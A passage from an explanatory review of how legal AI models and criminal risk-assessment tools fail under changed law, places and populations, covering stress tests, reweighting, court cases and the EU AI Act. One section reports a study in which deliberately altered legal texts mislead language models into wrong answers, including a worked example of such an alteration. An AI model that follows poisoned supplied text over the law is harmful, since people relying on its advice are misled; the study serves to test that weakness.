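With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did much worse than guessing when the old rule applied, so it was making a consistent mistake about dates. More reasoning helped both models a lot, though GPT-5 improved little beyond the low setting. The suspected error in the Indian study was applying a rule that was too old, but here the models failed more often when the older rule was correct. A general instruction to prefer recent law could therefore make some answers worse.

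Only eight of the 100 questions involve an amended statute. The others involve laws that the Constitutional Court struck down or precedents that later rulings reversed, so the results show more about how models handle dates than how they handle amendments. Stronger models have since appeared, and the large gains from a little more reasoning suggest these newer models could do better.

### The same legal problem in different cities

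A chatbot may also be more accurate about the law in one place than in another. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned posts from an online legal advice forum into 100 short problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They removed local details, then asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Two lawyers looked up the laws that the models cited and checked the models' summaries against the text.

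Across 900 answers, the rate of false or inaccurate summaries differed significantly between the cities. When asked what happens to a criminal case in Sydney if the defendant flees, one model cited a section as allowing an arrest warrant, but the section was about challenging a decision to revoke parole. The models date from late 2024, so current error rates are probably lower. The comparison also covers only large, English-speaking cities, and Curran and colleagues suspect that differences would be greater for places with less text in their languages.

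In one study, researchers asked every question ten times and found that more consistent answers were less likely to be false. A lawyer could easily repeat a question and treat inconsistent answers as a warning sign, which may be more useful than asking a model how confident it is. This check would not reliably catch outdated law, however, because a model that has learned an old rule well could repeat it all ten times.

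### Does looking up the law solve the problem?

Retrieval, which means searching a collection of legal texts and giving the results to the model, could help when the model's training data is out of date or the jurisdiction is unfamiliar. The model doesn't need retraining, and staff can add an amendment to the collection on the day it takes effect. But the search has to return the version of the law that governs the case.

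A model can get a case wrong if it is given the wrong version of a statute, as a Thai case shows. A woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. A model given the current text answered that the sister was entitled to the payment, but the same model reached the court's result when given the earlier text.

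For *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 51% cite law that has since changed. For the Supreme Court, the figure is 67%. They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of the law. After two years, 2.3% of the citations in one part of their own earlier benchmark no longer matched the law.

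To test how much using the wrong version of a law affects answers, the researchers gave 13 models with downloadable weights the sections a court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Three AI graders scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme. Where the law had been amended, scores were 0.25 points lower with the current text than with the original. Where it had been repealed, there was no current text to supply, and scores were 0.79 points lower. Among the amended laws, the whole loss came from changes to the rule that decided the case, which lowered scores by 0.45 points, while changes to the wording alone had no effect.

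These averages are small, and the correct version raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. Most of the benefit was better reasoning. But the models usually cited the right section numbers with either version, so a clerk who checked only that the cited section exists would miss the use of the wrong version.

The researchers then let the models search for the law themselves. Searching only the law in force on the decision date, instead of today's law, raised scores by 0.11 points for amended law and 0.47 for repealed law. The gain was smaller than when the models received the right sections, partly because the search found only 48% of the sections the courts had used, compared with 40% when searching today's law.

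Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ran 33 models, including recent ones, on 500 of the cases. The table shows a selection. The searches and the supplied sections use the law in force on the decision date.

| Model | From memory | With search | Right sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
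| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Search helped 27 of the 33 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most and scored as well with search as when it was given the right sections. Six models scored lower with search, including Qwen3-8B, which never used the tool. Extra training on Thai or legal text helped much less than search, raising scores from memory by about half a point at best. A court that wants a cheap model for local law should therefore check that the model uses the search tool before paying for special training.

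The strongest models needed search least, but their scores without search may overstate their ability, because the cases are real rulings and the models could have seen some of them in training. Claude Fable 5 prepared the case records and an older Claude model was one of the three graders, which might favour other Claude models. Any such effect is probably limited, because human reviewers checked every case against the ruling and the reference answers are the courts' own words.

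Even when given the right sections, models from the commercial providers reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers, and the downloadable models did so in 39% to 79%. Better search cannot fix those errors, and access to the live web does not guarantee that a model will use what it finds. In the Indian study, Perplexity searched the web but still made up a seven-day notice period where the amended statute requires 30 days.

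Models can also fail when a search finds only some of the relevant law. Jung and colleagues gave models an incomplete set of statutes and asked which other provision they needed, if any. GPT-5 chose correctly 72% of the time with minimal reasoning, but 65% with more. More reasoning had helped the same model with dates, but the researchers suspect that here it led the model to fill in the missing law from memory.

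Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend that system builders keep repealed laws in the collection and have the software filter by date, so that the model doesn't have to choose a version. Someone still has to supply the right date. The Thai tests mostly use the date of the decision, but the Korean questions show that the date of the act can matter too. Case law is harder to filter than statutes because a later ruling may weaken a precedent without formally overruling it. Santosh and Vuong point out that a case with very similar wording may no longer apply, or may come from the wrong jurisdiction, and a similarity search could still rank it first.

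## What a stress test can and cannot show

Researchers found the failures on Ukrainian and Thai cases because they chose test cases by date or by the version of the law that applied. A stress test evaluates a model on cases deliberately chosen or altered to differ from the training population, and a court can run one before it adopts a model. The results cover only the changes the testers thought to try, and they are imprecise for groups with few cases.

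### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that models with almost identical scores on an ordinary test can differ widely under stress. They trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions had the same design and training data and differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, every version got between 83.4% and 84.4% of the answers right. On sentences with spelling mistakes, extra negations or misleading word overlap, the scores varied much more. A version that did well on one stress test was often no better than the others on another.

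Some of these hidden differences matter for fairness. In another experiment, 100 versions identified whom a pronoun referred to, and all were right about 96% of the time. But some relied much more than others on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a version's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted where it fell in that range.

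A stress test result applies only to the version of the model tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data, a court has to test it again.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: scoring a model separately on each group, using test data that differ from the training data in a known way, and altering details of individual cases. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists uses of stress tests in medical imaging, language tasks and clinical prediction. Hu and colleagues report in their survey of benchmarks that researchers who test legal language models for fairness and robustness often alter details of a case or try to mislead the model.

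### A procedure for one court

Suppose a county court is considering a tool that flags defendants who are likely to miss a hearing. The developer has 60,000 records from 12 other counties, covering 2016 to 2025. The court releases about 1,500 defendants a year and would start using the tool in 2027.

The court begins by writing down whom the tool will score, when, and for which decision, because a test can easily use different people or a different moment. Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions during a sentence. Singh and Castillo tested it in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (June 2026) using each person's last assessment, usually from six to nine months before release. Their results may not hold for assessments made years earlier. The court should also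 decide before the test which results would rule the tool out, because a bad result is easier to excuse once everyone has seen it. For example, it might refuse to accept an error rate above 40% for any group on its list.

The developer then trains the tool on records from 2016 to 2023 and tests it on 2024 and 2025. Such a test can catch problems like the one in Singh and Castillo's study, which a random split would have hidden. Reoffending in Catalonia means returning to prison for a new crime within five years, so the researchers could include people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they had already reoffended by the test year. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. One type of scoring model was right for 76% of the training cases but only 65% of the 2019 releases, and the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly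 flagged rose from 26% to 43%.

Next, the developer trains the tool on 11 of the 12 counties and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each county. The spread of results matters more than the average. If the new court is like a random draw from the same pool of counties, there is a 1 in 13 chance that the tool does worse there than in any of the 12. One version of the test should leave out a county and the latest years together, since the tool will face a new county and a later period at the same time.

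The developer also reweights the test cases to match the court's caseload, using the formula in the next section. In each of these tests, the developer reports ranking, calibration and both kinds of error for every group, because a tool that works for women overall may still fail for women in the latest years or in counties absent from its training data.

Staff can then change one detail of a record at a time. Adding a missed hearing should raise the predicted risk, while changing the defendant's name should not affect it. As with LawShift's amended statutes, staff need both kinds of test to catch a model that ignores every change. If a tool has only a few inputs, they can run every combination through the software and compare the results with the published formula, much as the Dutch inspectors did.

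Suppose a new law lets lawyers attend minor hearings in a defendant's place. Missed hearings should fall, but a points table has no input for the law, so its scores cannot change in response. The court learns that it should stop using the tool when such a law takes effect, until someone has recalibrated it. Good design can sometimes make a test unnecessary. For example, Singh and Castillo coded every fact so that a higher value meant more risk and allowed no negative weights, so progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score in their models.

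The court also needs rules for when the software should not score a defendant, such as when a key fact is missing, few training records resemble the defendant, or the relevant law has just changed. Staff would use a structured questionnaire for these defendants instead. They should count the unscored defendants in each group, since a tool can look accurate just by leaving out the people it would score least accurately.

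After adoption, staff check the inputs every month and the outcomes as cases close. A sudden jump in recorded missed hearings may come from new software. Staff can check outcomes only if somebody records them. In Catalonia, officials worked out by hand who had reoffended, which took so long that RisCanvi often lacked recent training data. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal definition, and its results matched the official ones for every release from 2010 to 2015. They still recommend labelling a test set by hand for periodic checks.

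### Reweighting the test cases

The developer's records may contain a different mix of cases from the court's. Reweighting estimates how the tool would do on the court's mix by giving each test record with facts x the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x).

Here p_target(x) is how common such cases are in the court, and p_train(x) is how common they are in the developer's records. Suppose felonies make up 40% of the developer's records and 70% of the court's. Each felony record gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, and each misdemeanour record gets 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. If the tool is wrong about 38% of felony defendants and 22% of misdemeanour defendants, its error rate is 28.4% on the developer's mix. On the court's mix it is

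0.40 × 1.75 × 38% + 0.60 × 0.5 × 22% = 33.2%.

When each record contains dozens of facts, an analyst cannot count every combination, but can instead train a second model to tell the two sets of records apart. If the sets are the same size, w(x) is the probability that a record with facts x came from the court, divided by the probability that it came from the developer.

Schrouff and colleagues used weights of this kind to balance their American and Colombian patients by age and sex, but three of 27 skin condition categories still differed significantly in frequency. A court could similarly match defendants by charge and age, then check whether appearance rates still differ.

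Reweighting fails if the developer has no cases of some kind that the court sees, because p_train(x) is then zero for those cases. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example of using emergency-department records to predict how a model will do in intensive care, where some events occur that are never seen in an emergency department. Reweighting also fails under concept shift. It can give more weight to people from an outlying town, but their records still show how they behaved before the free bus started running.

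Large weights make the result imprecise. Suppose only 100 of 5,000 test records are felonies, but felonies are half the court's caseload. Each felony record then gets a weight of 25. A common estimate of the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 392 here, so the test is roughly as precise as one with 392 unweighted records.

### Searching for the worst plausible mix

The court may not know its future mix of cases, but it can set limits on how much the mix will change. Suppose it expects each group's share of cases to stay between half and double its present level. To find the worst mix within those limits, an analyst gives every group its minimum share, then assigns the remainder to the group with the highest error rate until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, and so on until the shares add up to 100%.

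| Defendants | Share now | Error rate | Share in worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, misdemeanour | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Rural, misdemeanour | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| City, felony | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Rural, felony | 10% | 47% | 20% |

The error rate rises from 28.4% now to 33.5% in the worst mix. That overall rate is tolerable, but the tool is wrong about 47% of rural felony defendants, which exceeds the court's 40% limit. The software could be set to give this whole group no score. Its error rate on everyone else would be 26.3%, but one defendant in ten would go unscored.

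This search works only for groups that somebody has named. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method that needs only a list of characteristics, such as age, race and income. An analyst trains a second model to predict the tool's error from those characteristics, then averages the error over the worst-served share of people, α. In the table, the worst-served 20% are all the rural felony defendants and an equal number of city felony defendants, with an average error of 41%. The analyst can also set a limit on acceptable error and find the smallest α that meets it, which is 24% for a limit of 40%. Any group defined by place and charge that makes up at least 24% of defendants therefore has an average error of 40% or less, but smaller groups have no such guarantee.

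The method can find combinations of characteristics for which a model performs badly, even when checking each characteristic separately would miss the problem. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues found that a prediction model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. They set α to 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data.

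A search like this may settle on a mix of defendants that could never occur. Subbaswamy and colleagues deal with this by letting the user hold some characteristics fixed. A court could keep ages and charges as they are and vary only the share of defendants without a phone. Li and colleagues say the proof behind the method's estimates contains important errors, so a court should not put much trust in the estimates' stated precision.

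The worst mix of cases also depends on what the court wants to avoid. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) studied models that help allocate scarce resources and found that the worst shift by one measure often differed considerably from the worst by another. If the court has 50 free taxi rides to give out, the caseload with the most wrong flags may not be the one that sends the most rides to people who would have come to court anyway.

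### Models that disagree about individuals

Two models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people. Singh and Castillo measured how often this happens with models that could replace RisCanvi. They used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to build simple scoring models with whole-number weights, and kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups.

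Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. The labels of the remaining people, more than 550, depended on which model the prison chose. Most of these people were close to the cutoff between the two labels.

The researchers stress that the disagreement was limited, and it could have been much greater. By their formula, 78 models that are each right 70% of the time could agree as little as 57% of the time on average. Earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS records, often found more disagreement. The ban on negative weights and the similar error gaps may have made the Catalan models more alike. But the 78 are only a sample of the possible models, and others of similar accuracy could disagree about more people.

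The models' weights varied a lot even though their predictions mostly agreed. A prison could therefore defend most of its predictions by pointing to other good models, but it could not claim that its weight for education, for example, was the only reasonable one.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. They argue that when a decision can punish someone, the institution should bear the consequences of the doubt. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they have no way to show that an equally good model would have rated their risk lower.

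| 2019 releases | RisCanvi | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 31.1% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 27.8% |

RisCanvi and the new rule have almost the same overall accuracy but make very different errors. RisCanvi gets most of its correct answers by predicting that people will not reoffend, which is true of 71% of them. The new rule finds far more reoffenders but also wrongly flags more than five times as many people. A court has to decide which errors are worse before it can say which tool is better.

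Part of the rule's success may come simply from flagging fewer people, since the training data contained too many reoffenders. The researchers compared the rule with averaging the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest risk. A comparison with a single model and a higher cutoff would show how much the rule itself adds.

### Altering the legal text

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (August 2026), tested how language models respond to subtle changes in the legal texts they are given. They used 1,127 multiple-choice questions, each about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing, correcting or extending it. Seven models answered from memory, then with the true texts, then with altered ones. The altered texts contained changed dates, exceptions or links between laws, or added distracting details, but never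 stated the wrong answer outright.

In one question, a 1983 regulation replaces the rules on catching saithe but leaves herring under an earlier regulation. The altered version moves the herring rules elsewhere and adds that the new regulation applies to all fishing voyages that end after its publication and replaces all temporary arrangements. A reader of this version could easily conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

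The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25%.

| Model | From memory | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

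Six of the seven models scored below chance with the altered texts, so the alterations were leading them to particular wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, but it must have changed most of those answers when given the altered texts. Even a few alterations greatly reduced accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B got 35.7% of the questions right when only a fifth of the passages were altered.

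The instructions included a warning that details might be misleading. Still, a careful lawyer who saw only the altered fishing regulation might well give the same wrong answer. The test is good evidence that models follow the supplied text over what they learned in training, but weaker evidence that they reason badly about law. The alterations were also deliberate attacks, and merely outdated texts did much less harm in the Thai tests. A court's best protection is probably to check the supplied text against the official register.

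Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to mislead. An alternative explanation is that stronger models make better use of any text, true or false. Llama-3.1 8B was misled least by the altered texts but also gained least from the true ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several ran with limited reasoning, so current systems may be harder to mislead. Another language model wrote the questions and the alterations, and three more checked a sample of 100 questions.

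In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right answer to standard legal exam questions 65% of the time when it saw the four options without the question, and GPT-OSS 120B did so 60% of the time. They must have picked up patterns in the options or remembered the questions. A court can delete the facts of each case to run the same check on a model that predicts rulings. If the model still does well, its score on the full cases is weak evidence that it understands the facts.

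### How many cases a test needs

If a model is right about a share p of n test cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 9.0 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.8 with 2,500. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 25 times as many cases make it only five times smaller.

Suppose a test uses 2,500 defendants, of whom 100 speak little English, and the tool's accuracy for those 100 has fallen from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Looking at the 100 separately helps, but even if the court knows that accuracy used to be exactly 70%, a standard significance test would miss the fall more than 40% of the time.

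The court would need records for about 900 members of this group to reduce the margin of error to 3 percentage points. The group makes up 4% of defendants, so the court would need records for about 22,400 people in total, or 15 years of releases. By then the oldest records would be out of date.

Real data sets have the same problem. Only 655 of the 17,542 Catalan releases were of women. If women made up the same share in 2019, the test set had about 70 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-condition model on several skin types, one of which had only 109 images. They expected that to be too few for a reliable result, and random variation could easily explain the differences they saw.

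The best remedy is for courts to share records and for testers to collect extra cases from small groups. But pooling records is valid only if the tool works the same way for a group everywhere, which testers should check with the test of left-out counties. If there are still too few records, the court should report the full range of accuracy that fits the data. A result of 65% with a margin of 9 points does not show that the tool is safe for the group.

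Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. If a court runs 20 independent checks at the usual 5% threshold on a tool with no faults, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. The court should choose the most important groups in advance and repeat any alarming result on new cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Missed hearings show up within months, but reoffending takes years to observe. Singh and Castillo had to wait until 2024 to know who among the people released in 2019 had reoffended within five years. When their study appeared, the most recently released people in it had been out for more than six years. Most reoffenders in Catalonia commit their new offence within a year of release, so a court that checked after one year would catch many problems sooner, but it would miss a change that affects only later reoffending.

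Some outcomes can't be observed, such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of the 700 miss a hearing. The rate among released defendants is 20%, but the rate for all 1,000, had all been released, could be anywhere from 14% (if all 300 jailed defendants would have appeared) to 44% (if none would have).

The gap is widest at the top of the scale, where a score matters most. Suppose 100 people get the highest score, judges release 30, and 12 of those miss court. The tool's records show a 40% rate, but if judges had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 82%. Reweighting the released defendants to resemble the jailed ones helps only if the judges relied on facts in the records. If they jailed people because of something they saw in the courtroom, two defendants with identical records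 may have different risks.

Partial identification means reporting such a range and then narrowing it with assumptions that people can debate. If jailed defendants are at least as risky as released ones, the overall rate is between 20% and 44%. If they are also no more than twice as risky, it is between 20% and 26%. A critic who rejects the second assumption can see that it lowers the upper bound from 44% to 26%.

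Differences between judges can narrow the range without such assumptions. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, of whom 21% miss a hearing. The overall rate must then be between 18.9% and 28.9%, because only a tenth of the outcomes are missing. This works only if the assignment is random and the judge has enough cases. It also leaves out the people whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

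### Changes nobody thought to test

A Ukrainian court that tested a model in 2021 could have held out its latest years and several regions, and still would have had no cases decided under martial law. Searching for the mix of cases on which the model performs worst covers some surprises, since nobody has to predict which mix will occur, but it can only rearrange the kinds of case already on file. Rules for when the model should refuse to answer help if a new case looks unusual, but not if it looks familiar and the law behind it has changed.

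Introducing the tool in stages limits the harm from such surprises. In the first months, the tool would score defendants without showing the scores to judges, and staff would compare the scores with what happened. This would test the tool on current defendants, with the court's own software and record-keeping, before it could affect anyone. Staff would have a good chance of catching a mistake like the swapped Dutch formulas.

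The court could then use the scores only to decide who gets a reminder call or a lift to court, where a wrong score does little harm. If that went well, the court could show judges the scores in a random half of cases. Comparing the two halves would show whether the scores improve decisions, which no test on old records can do. The comparison would also help with monitoring, where a defendant who appears only because of a reminder makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

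Staff should also watch how people the court's plan does not cover use the scores. Singh and Castillo cite reports that Catalan prison staff had lowered some high RisCanvi ratings and given their reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original ratings to oppose parole.

Staged use is slow, and it does not solve the problem of small groups. Six months of silent scoring in this court would cover about 750 released defendants. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 3.3 points overall, but 16 points for a group that makes up 4% of those defendants, or about 30 people.

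## Who must show that a tool works for the people before the court

Testing takes records, staff and time, and an agency may never do it unless the law requires it. If nobody has tested a tool on people like the defendant, a legal challenge depends on who has to prove what. Courts in Canada and Wisconsin reached very different results in cases about tools that lacked such a test.

### Ewert and the duty to check

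In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada had used to assess him. Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The service used one of the tools, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, to assess the risk of reoffending as well as psychopathy. The other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. They include the Static-99, the forerunner of the STATIC-99R that Dutch probation uses. Researchers had developed and tested all five mostly on non-Indigenous people. The scores influenced Ewert's security level, decisions on his requests for escorted absences and whether the service recommended parole.

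Ewert first complained in 2000. The service replied in 2005 that it was reviewing its tools, and courts relied on that assurance when they dismissed an earlier case in 2007 and 2008. No evidence showed that the service ever finished the review. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, quotes an internal email in which a service employee predicted that Ewert would win and wrote that such tools inflated the risk ratings of Indigenous prisoners. The service had already stopped using a different tool on Indigenous prisoners because of similar concerns.

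The evidence about the five tools themselves was thin. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, believed the tools were probably less accurate for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small.

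The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert in 2016 because he had not shown that the tools gave false results or were likely to. As Matychuk points out, this meant he needed evidence that only his opponent could produce. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling based on the statute, which requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Ewert therefore had to prove that the service had failed to take those steps, not that any score was wrong. In practice, he needed to show some reason to doubt the scores. The service's own long-standing concerns provided that reason, and the trial judge had found that research would be difficult but feasible.

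Seven of the nine judges agreed on this. The other two thought that "information" meant facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so the service only had to record test scores correctly. In their view, Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead.

The missing research was enough to win his statutory claim, but his claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, failed. To win on liberty, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, but a tool can have that connection even if it predicts less well for one group. To win on equality, he needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, which he did not have.

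The court declared that the service had broken the law. It did not ban the tools or cancel any decision about Ewert. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous people, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them on that group or change how it used them.

### What happened after the ruling

Indigenous Watchdog records a recommendation that in 2019–20 the service publicly explain its response to the ruling and hire outside experts to test all the tools it used on Indigenous offenders. Some of the service's later research was on a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level. McKendy, Woodard and Keown (2023), in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders*, found that the scale still predicted outcomes for Indigenous men, and *Revalidation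 of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* reached the same conclusion for women.

Public Safety Canada, a government ministry, evaluated one of the disputed tools in a ten-year follow-up study of men with a history of sexual offences. The risk estimates of the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, matched the rate at which Indigenous men reoffended, and the study found no evidence of cultural bias. A related tool, the Static-2002R, overestimated Indigenous men's risk. It was also worse at distinguishing men who reoffended from those who did not among the 101 Indigenous men (AUC 0.61) than among the 416 white men (AUC 0.72).

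The difference in AUC is uncertain. If about 15 of the 101 Indigenous men committed a new sexual offence, for example, the margin of error on the AUC of 0.61 would be roughly 0.16. The study still supports the court's insistence on research. Both tools score sexual offenders in a similar way, so without testing them it would have been hard to guess that only one would overestimate Indigenous men's risk.

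A good test result does not show that using a tool is fair. In *Ewert v. Canada*, Hill and Wolfe (2020) object that the five tools rely heavily on facts a prisoner can't change, such as criminal history and age at the time of the offence. They cite the law professor David Milward, who accepts that some studies found criminal history to predict reoffending reliably for both Indigenous and other prisoners. But he argues that colonial oppression and the social conditions it left behind are a large part of why Indigenous people come into contact with the justice system. A tool could therefore be accurate for Indigenous prisoners, and using it could still keep them in prison longer because of the effects of colonial oppression.

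### Loomis and the written warning

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes a gap like the one in Ewert's case. COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and Wisconsin had not finished studying how well the tool worked in the state. Loomis's expert testified that a sentencing judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis could check the answers about his record that went into the score, but the developer kept the weights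 secret.

The court agreed that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but held that judges could consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. A judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

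The court also required a written warning with every COMPAS report. The warning addresses distribution shift by telling the judge that nobody has completed a validation study for a Wisconsin population, and that tools need constant monitoring and "re-norming" as populations change. Re-norming means updating the comparison group that gives a score its meaning. The rest of the warning says that the weights are secret, that the scores rely on group data, that COMPAS may be biased against minorities, and that it was not designed for sentencing. The court wanted the warning updated as new evidence appeared.

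A warning that nobody has checked a model alerts a judge that its score may be wrong but doesn't show how to correct it. In the Chicago study, an outdated model's 40% really meant about 21%, and a judge who knew that could adjust the estimate. Without such a check, the judge could not tell whether 40% was too high, too low or about right. An excellent tool and a useless one would carry the same warning until somebody tested them.

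*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment on the case in the Harvard Law Review, makes a similar criticism. It argues that the warning omits how serious the doubts about COMPAS are, and that most judges lack the knowledge to discount a score sensibly. It also cites research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees even when it is unreliable. A judge who reads the warning and intends to ignore the score might therefore still give a longer sentence because of the score. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies exist.

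Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in Loomis's case but wanted sentencing judges to put a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant on the record. That would at least force someone to look for local evidence. The majority said that places using such tools must be able to maintain and monitor them, but it set no deadline for a Wisconsin study and let courts keep using COMPAS in the meantime.

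The two cases were decided on different legal grounds, so their outcomes don't necessarily show that Canadian judges were stricter about evidence. Ewert won because a statute made the prison service responsible for accuracy. His constitutional claims failed, as did Loomis's claim that his right to due process had been violated. Once the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, Loomis had little chance of showing that the missing study had harmed him.

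### What Europe asks for in advance

The European Union's AI Act places duties on those who supply and use certain AI systems, even if no one has complained. Its high-risk systems include those that law enforcement authorities use to estimate a person's risk of offending or reoffending, and those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) explains that suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks and data, allow human oversight, and make their systems sufficiently transparent, accurate and robust.

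Three of these duties concern distribution shift. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including for the groups it will be used on. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life and to withstand errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. If an agency scored Dutch suspects with a tool built on a Swedish prison sample, this would raise obvious questions under Article 10, though a good local validation could answer some of them. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave much room for argument, and the Act doesn't set a minimum AUC or a maximum gap between groups. Suppliers of most high-risk systems, including those for risk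 assessment, also check their own compliance without an outside assessor.

The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but that date is no longer reliable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as risk assessment.

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch inspectors' report, concludes that OxRec is a high-risk AI system and that the Act will apply to it only from 2030. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply, but a significant change to a system's design can make the duties apply earlier. This could discourage updates, because an agency that retrained its tool on local data might have to meet the full requirements sooner than one that kept using old weights, even though the retrained tool might fit its population better.

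Whether the Act covers OxRec is open to dispute. The inspectors consider it a form of machine learning because its developers trained it on records of prisoners whose later offences were known. They do not count STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 as AI, because people devised the scoring rules.

Bijlsma and colleagues find the first conclusion defensible but far from certain. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from input how to produce an output. OxRec's developers used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. They chose the facts and how to combine them, and the method estimated only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations itself, for example by treating young people with many convictions as a separate risk group. But this difference does not cleanly separate statistics from machine learning, because some simple spam filters also estimate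 only weights, and most people call them machine learning. The Commission's guidelines support a broad definition, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

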